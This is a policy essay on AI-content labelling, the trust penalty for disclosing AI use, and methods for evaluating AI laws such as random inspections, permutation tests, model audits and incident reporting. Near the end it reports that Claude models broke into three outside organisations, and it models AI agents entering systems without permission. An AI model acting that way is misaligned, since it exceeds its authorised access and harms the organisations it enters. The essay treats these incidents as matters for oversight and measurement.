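*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced belief in true posts and willingness to share them. The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made true science posts less credible but false ones more credible. The increased credibility of false posts conflicts with the studies of images, and one small experiment is not enough to establish it. The loss of belief in true content has much better support.

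### The penalty for honest disclosure

Disclosure rules depend on the cooperation of people who use AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that disclosing AI use lowers others' trust in the person who discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (University of Arizona) reports that trust fell by 16% among students who learned that a professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a company's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when a graphic designer disclosed it.

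The penalty was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it didn't disappear. It also remained when disclosure was mandatory, so a law can't remove it just by making everyone disclose. There seem to be exceptions. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI use in news writing, found that only some disclosures lowered readers' trust.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their AI use. Whether it pays to stay silent therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If *D* is the trust lost by disclosing and *E* the trust lost by exposure, concealment costs less on average when

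probability of exposure < *D* ÷ *E*.

Suppose a designer loses 20 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 40 by hiding it and being found out. The designer then keeps more trust on average by staying silent if the chance of being found out is below 50%. A fine for concealment would lower that threshold, but only if the authorities find and punish enough offenders.

Creators who don't disclose their use of AI on social media have had little chance of being exposed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2025 audit of TikTok accounts that specialised in AI content. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%.

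These figures show that creators could easily conceal AI use, but not that they did so because of the trust penalty. Some may not have known about the rule or may have forgotten to add the label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who decide whether to disclose based on how they expect audiences and platforms to react, which is a plausible account of their incentives. A direct test would tell a randomly chosen group of creators that labels reduce engagement, then compare how often they and the remaining creators disclose AI use.

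### Effects on purchases and likes

Most of these experiments measure survey responses, but *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) measured purchases. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%, to slightly less than inexperienced workers sold (4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times as much).

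The fall in sales doesn't show whether disclosure was good for customers, some of whom may have been glad to be able to hang up on a machine. Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to prejudice, because customers considered the identified chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic even though it was just as competent. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, so companies have a reason to delay, and a disclosure rule needs to specify the timing. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before, so the 80% figure is a poor estimate of the effect today, when more than a billion people use AI.

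*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) studied TikTok before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%.

The TikTok data alone can't establish that the labels caused the fall in engagement, because TikTok didn't randomise its policy, creators decided which posts to label, and some may have changed what they posted. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments and again found that disclosure reduced engagement. Viewers felt less personal connection to a creator who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Disclosures that signalled more effort had a smaller negative effect.

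Copenhagen Business School reports similar results from a 2026 study by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer. People engaged less with identical content when it carried an AI label, but the drop was much smaller if the label said "AI-enhanced" instead of "AI-generated". But *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) found no fall in engagement, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note. Wittenberg and colleagues also found no clear effect of the "AI-generated" label on liking or sharing, though a survey of a few thousand people could easily miss a fall of 7% or 8%.

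### China's labelling rule

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-made text, images, audio and video since September 2025, with penalties for removing them. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing users' beliefs or behaviour before and after the rule, though China ought to be the best place to observe the effects of a labelling law.

Caixin Global (2025) reports that Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, requires creators to declare AI use and adds a warning to suspected AI content when they don't. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, also reserves the right to label posts itself. But Douyin had been labelling AI content under its own rules since 2023, so comparing the months before and after September 2025 would measure only the effect of stricter labelling there, and could miss most of the effect of labels.

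Xiong's *The Label Mandate* reports that seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos in one week of January 2026, after regulators launched a campaign against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas and of portrayals of historical figures. The removals show that the platforms responded to official pressure about these videos, but the count doesn't measure how much AI content lacked a label or whether viewers had become harder to deceive.

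*An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* describes a planned trial that may provide better evidence. The researchers intend to randomise several kinds of AI label on a major knowledge-sharing platform and record clicks and likes as well as survey answers.

### From the effect of a label to the effect of a law

Experiments measure how people respond to a label that researchers show them. A disclosure law has a smaller average effect, because much AI content is unlabeled and many viewers miss the labels that exist.

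Suppose a label lowers belief in a fake image by 10 points among people who notice it. If 30% of fakes carry a label, and half of viewers notice the label when there is one, the average effect is

10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 1.5 points.

The 30% is realistic. In its October 2025 audit, Indicator found that platforms had correctly labelled about a third of its test posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts about politically and socially sensitive topics from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026. The platforms had labelled 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes. They labelled 61% of the AI images and videos that the researchers uploaded themselves, but these files still carried the hidden signals that platforms look for. Other users may have removed those signals before posting.

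The assumption that half of viewers notice the label is much less certain, because no one seems to have measured this on real social media feeds. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they missed the label at first even though they had only one post to look at, so people scrolling through a feed probably miss labels more often.

Most experiments report the average effect on everyone who saw the labelled post, including those who overlooked the label. If that average was 10 points and 80% of participants noticed the label, the effect on those who noticed was 10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5 points. The overall effect in the example would be about 1.9 points. Multiplying the 10-point average by 0.50 would count some of the inattention twice.

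The calculation so far leaves out the 70% of fakes that are unlabelled. If people who notice labels become 2 points more likely to believe these fakes, this adds 2 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.7 points to overall belief in fakes, and the net reduction falls from 1.5 points to 0.8. The reduction would disappear if the increase were about 4.3 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues estimated an increase of only 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, so their results suggest that labels still reduce belief in fakes overall, though by less than 1.5 points.

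This total still includes the effect of labels that platforms would have added without the law, which an evaluator should exclude. If platforms would have labelled 20% of fakes voluntarily and the law raised this to 30%, the law's direct effect would be 10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.5 points. An evaluator should also weight posts by views, because a label matters far more on a widely seen post. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified had a median of 160,000 views.

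## Planning an evaluation before a rule takes effect

Much of the evidence an evaluator needs is lost unless someone collects it early, because companies overwrite web pages, delete logs and change their behaviour once they know a law is coming. For example, a cheap survey in August 2025, the month before China's labelling rule began, could have recorded what Chinese users believed about online videos, but nobody can find that out now. Lawmakers also lose some options when a law starts, such as choosing at random which companies must comply first.

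### What to settle in advance

Officials should begin by writing down whose behaviour the rule is meant to change, in what way, by how much and by when. Otherwise supporters and critics can each pick a measure of success after they have seen the results. A goal like "improve transparency" is too vague to test, so officials should write something like "By 2029 the state will learn of at least half of all incidents, up from about a fifth."

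They also need a register of covered companies as the denominator that researchers in New York lacked. It should include companies that claim to be exempt, each with a signed reason. Suppose 80 companies register as covered and 20 claim exemption. If inspectors check ten of those claims at random and reject three, about six of the 20 are probably covered, so the best estimate of the denominator is 86. Companies with valid exemptions may also be a useful comparison group.

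Baseline data should predate a rule's announcement, which can come long before the rule becomes law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to expand incident reporting under SB 53 to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Legislators could not propose a bill until they returned on 7 December. A developer that expected a wider reporting duty could have started keeping better incident records in September, so a baseline from 2027 could already include part of the law's effect.

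A bill can require companies to preserve the logs they already have. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, gives the EU's AI Office a similar power. The office can order companies whose AI systems it supervises to keep any data it needs to assess compliance, but it can't recover logs they never kept.

Some inspections should be random, so that officials can estimate the compliance rate as well as catch offenders. If possible, they should also assign companies' starting dates at random. If half the covered companies, chosen by lot, start a year before the others, officials can use the later group to estimate roughly what would have happened without the rule.

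The EU has staggered its start dates, though not by lottery. Under the Omnibus, duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Researchers could compare the two groups during the eight months between these dates, but the groups differ in many other ways. Systems already on the market are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so researchers could also compare systems released just before and just after each date. However, some companies may release a system early or postpone a redesign to stay exempt, which would bias the comparison. Postponed redesigns would also be a reversed effect if they kept older, less safe designs in use.

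Definitions need to stay the same long enough to compare one year with the next. In November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If lawmakers agree, the number of reports will probably rise even if nothing else changes. The state could account for this by counting incidents under both definitions. For example, if it received three reports under the old definition one year and 60 under the new one the next, but only four of the 60 also met the old definition, the comparable change would be from three to four. The shorter deadline would still complicate the comparison, since companies would have less time to rule out false alarms before reporting.

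It also helps to record types of incident separately, including serious events that fall outside the legal definition. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is one of SB 53's four types of critical safety incident, as reproduced by the law firm Steptoe, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model without creating a reportable incident, as long as no one was hurt as a result.

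Evaluators should decide which signs would suggest that a rule has backfired before they see any results. For a disclosure rule, these might be fewer promises that outsiders can check, less internal monitoring, or more work moved to exempt contractors. If evaluators test five independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. They should therefore name one main indicator in advance and treat surprises in the others as leads to investigate.

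### Statistical tests with very few companies

Many standard significance tests work poorly with only a handful of companies. A permutation test suits such small samples better. The researcher relabels the companies as covered or uncovered in every possible way and counts how many groupings produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three covered developers improve their disclosure scores by 22, 15 and 9 points, and three uncovered developers improve by 8, 4 and 1. There are

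6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose which three of the six to call covered. Only the actual grouping gives such a large gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. That is the lowest possible value with three companies in each group. It would be the same if the covered developers had improved by 90 points each.

The result is also fragile. If the third covered developer had improved by 6 points instead of 9, one other grouping (22, 15 and 8) would give a larger gap, and the p-value would rise to 2 in 20. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the opposite direction, cannot give a p-value below 2 in 20 here.

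With five covered and five uncovered developers there are 252 groupings, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 in 252, or about 0.004. The number of frontier developers is hard to increase, but researchers can score more uncovered developers. Three covered and ten uncovered developers give 286 groupings, slightly more than five of each. The additional developers need to be comparable, though, and researchers need their scores from before the law.

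The p-value has its usual meaning only if every grouping was equally likely, as in a lottery. Governments instead use compute and revenue thresholds, which pick out the largest developers. Those developers might have improved faster than others even without a law. A small p-value would then show that the covered group was unusual, but not why. Randomly assigning each company's starting date would solve this problem.

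### Synthetic control

When a rule affects only one company or one state, no single unaffected case may resemble it closely enough for a comparison. Synthetic control builds one from a weighted mix of several. The researcher chooses weights that make the mix follow the affected case as closely as possible before the rule, then compares the two afterwards:

effect = actual outcome − weighted average of the unaffected outcomes.

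In this invented example, equal weights give a perfect match for the three years before the rule.

| Disclosure score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (rule in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | 40 | 44 | 50 | 63 |
| Exempt developer A | 30 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| Exempt developer B | 50 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
| Half A, half B | 40 | 44 | 50 | 56 |

The estimated effect is 63 − 56 = 7 points. To judge whether 7 is unusual, the researcher can repeat the calculation for each exempt developer as if the rule had applied to it. With one covered developer and nine exempt ones, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.

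Real data on AI developers are usually too thin for synthetic control. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, has too few editions and has changed its indicators too much. With three earlier scores and ten exempt developers, many weighted averages might match the covered developer's past scores perfectly and still predict different scores for 2027. Matching can also be impossible. If the covered developer scores 70 and no exempt developer scores above 60, no weighted average will reach 70.

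Comparing American states wouldn't help much either. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the leading developers sell the same models in every state. Synthetic control is more promising for chip exports, because customs offices publish monthly figures for many products going back years.

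### Why audit results expire

Even a good baseline of a model that customers use online can go out of date, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. In September 2025, models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral each read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

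A year later, Facchini could re-audit only one of the four models. Two had been shut down, and a third was no longer available on the platform used for the first audit. OpenAI still offered the fourth, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it the same prompts. Taken together, the nine biases had changed (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37, and the advantage of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. But no individual change was significant in the stricter analysis, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample rather than the thousands of answers. So there is stronger evidence that the overall pattern changed than that any one bias did.

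The general finding held up better. Every model, including the newer replacements, favoured founders from elite universities in every run. But the bias could change form between versions. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, while its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts between the two groups shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

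Facchini's 2025 data don't show which model version answered each request, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back far enough to fill the gap. Facchini therefore can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the same model or substituted a different one. The saved prompts do show that the questions didn't change. An audit of an online model should record the date, the version requested, the version that answered, the settings and the exact prompts.

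The evaluation plan should also state what would trigger a repeat audit. An audit under New York's Local Law 144 is valid for up to a year, but providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six in their policies. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the redirection in a changelog, but users could not detect it from the model's responses. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirection, or the technical identifier returned with the model's answers changes.

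Those triggers would miss unannounced changes, so a short monthly test would also be useful. Auditors also need to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Over five weeks in autumn 2026, the elite advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini had repeated that test only once, so the rise could be a real change or ordinary variation. Running the baseline several times would have made it easier to tell which.

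### Choosing a method for each question

No single method can answer every question about a rule.

| Question | Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Register, with random checks of exemption claims | Company names, reasons for exemption | Some companies never register |
| Who complies? | Random inspection | Register, access to company records | Inspectors miss well-hidden violations |
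| What leaks? | Matching of two independent sources | Seizures, trade records or victims' reports | Both sources may miss the same cases |
| What changed? | Difference-in-differences, ideally with random starting dates | The same measure before and after, for both groups | Few companies, and exempt ones may copy covered ones |
| What reversed? | Indicators chosen in advance, bunching tests | Dated copies of documents, compute figures | Companies may respond in ways nobody expected |

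### A plan for an incident-reporting law

Suppose a state wants companies that run AI agents to report every case in which an agent enters a computer system without permission. The law will cover 60 companies, and until now the state has relied on voluntary reports. (The law and all its figures are invented.) The plan might be:

- The state aims to learn of at least half of all incidents by 2029, and to reduce the number of incidents per million hours of agent use.
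- Every company that runs agents above a certain volume joins a register, even if it claims an exemption.
- Companies must keep their existing security logs from 2026 and 2027.
- A lottery decides which 30 companies start reporting in January 2028. The other 30 start in January 2029.
- Inspectors visit 12 randomly chosen companies a year, six from each group, and search their logs for incidents.
- From 2027 an independent team collects incidents from victims, hosting companies and security firms, using one definition throughout.
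- Evaluators watch for less logging, slower discovery of incidents and agents moved to exempt contractors.

The state receives 20 voluntary reports in 2027 and 40 reports in 2029, when all 60 companies are covered. A newspaper might conclude that AI agents have become twice as dangerous, while the law's sponsor might say that companies have become twice as honest. The number of reports can't settle this, because

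reports = incidents × share reported.

The 40 reports could be a fifth of 200 incidents or half of 80. As with a second inspection, evaluators can distinguish between these cases by checking how many of the incidents on the independent team's list were also reported to the state.

| | 2027 | 2029, if reporting improved | 2029, if harm increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the state | 20 | 40 | 40 |
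| Incidents found by the independent team | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Incidents in both sources | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated share reported | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Estimated total incidents | 100 | 80 | 200 |

If the independent team found 40 incidents in 2029, the state could be fairly confident that reporting had improved, since a rise from 10 of 50 incidents reported to 20 of 40 is unlikely to be due to chance. It couldn't be confident that the number of incidents had fallen, because the 95% range for the share reported in 2029 is roughly 34% to 66%, which means the total could be anywhere from about 60 to 118.

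The estimated total would be too low if the team learned of incidents from news stories based on the state's own files. Developers' announcements have a similar weakness, because a company that announces an incident is probably also more willing than others to file a report. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The team would do better to collect incidents from the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

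The evaluation must also account for growth in AI use. If incidents doubled from 100 to 200 while hours of agent use quadrupled, total harm would rise but incidents per hour would halve. The state should publish both the total and the rate, because victims care about the total, while the rate is a better guide to whether companies have become more careful.

The lottery allows a separate test of whether the duty to report prevents incidents. Evaluators have to use the independent team's data for this, because those data cover both groups, while the second group has no duty to file reports in 2028. Suppose the team finds 45 incidents that year, 18 at companies that have started reporting and 27 at those that haven't. If the duty had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time. To reach the usual 5% standard, the first group would need 16 incidents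 or fewer, against 29 in the second, which is a reduction of about 45%. The state can calculate this threshold before the law begins. If it expects a smaller effect, it should plan to collect more data or avoid promising an answer after one year.

### What the review duties require

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act sets a schedule for the European Commission to review the Act. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must report on the transparency duties and the system of supervision, by August 2029 on the Act as a whole, and by August 2031 on enforcement. The 2028 report must pay particular attention to regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. The article does not require a baseline, a comparison group or an estimate of the compliance rate, but the Commission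 could collect such data by asking national authorities for information.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but did not change this schedule. The August 2028 report is therefore due eight months after the first set of those duties begins and on the same day that the second set begins. That is too early to measure much of an effect, but the delay gives the Commission until December 2027 to collect a baseline.

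The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on limited data: 547 responses to a public consultation and 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Most of the incidents came from media reports, and many happened outside Europe. The Commission acknowledged that the data were incomplete and used phrases such as "substantial part" instead of percentages. It also counted respondents who didn't comment on the list of prohibited uses as satisfied with it. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary, notes that there had been no reported breaches. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the rules for enforcing the prohibitions didn't apply until August 2026.

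SB 53 requires three annual reports, starting in January 2027. The attorney general must publish anonymised totals of whistleblower reports from developers' employees. The California Department of Technology's report covers only the definitions that determine who the law covers. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including whether a developer can tell before it starts training that the law will cover it. The department doesn't have to assess whether the law has changed what developers do. A California Assembly analysis explains that this report replaced a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have provided some of the missing evidence about the law's effect on developers.

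The Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised totals for critical safety incidents. According to the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, members of the public can also report incidents, which could provide a second source. But the office is required to review developers' reports but not the public's, and the totals include only incidents it has reviewed. If it reviewed more of the public's reports one year, the total could rise without any change in the number of incidents. The law doesn't require the office to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

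These totals may also arrive late. An analysis for the California Legislature found that the same office still had not finished 23 reviews of past disasters, some dating back to 2017. Disaster reviews are a different kind of work, but the backlog suggests that a legal deadline alone won't guarantee a report on time.

### Cost, confidentiality and delay

Small regulators may not have the money for all of this. New York's agency cited limited resources when it chose to wait for complaints rather than look for violations itself. The cheapest parts of a plan are often the ones that can't be done later, such as saving dated copies of public documents and asking companies to state why they consider themselves exempt. The analysis can wait until there is money for it. Inspections are expensive, but inspecting a random sample of companies costs far less than inspecting all of them. In the invented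 plan, each company has a one-in-five chance of a visit each year.

Companies reasonably worry that an incident report may reveal a security flaw or a trade secret. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't match them to other sources. The Office of Emergency Services could do the matching itself and publish only the number of incidents that appear in both the reports and the other sources. Another model is the Omnibus, which lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors. But there are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous total can identify a company. If the state reported one incident in a year when only one developer was in the news, readers could guess which it was. The public will sometimes have to accept less detail or wait longer for it.

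The hardest objection to answer is that planning an evaluation could delay the rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes how governments that act too soon may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Early choices, such as how officials sort incident reports, can also last for years, which is a good reason to plan the evaluation while drafting the law. Most of that work delays nothing, but a staggered start leaves some companies uncovered for longer. That may be acceptable for rules on advertising labels, but much less so for rules on incidents that could kill people. For such incidents, lawmakers could apply the rule to every company on the same day and randomise only which ones are inspected early. Evaluators would learn how much the inspections add, but they would need another comparison to measure the effect of the rule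 itself.
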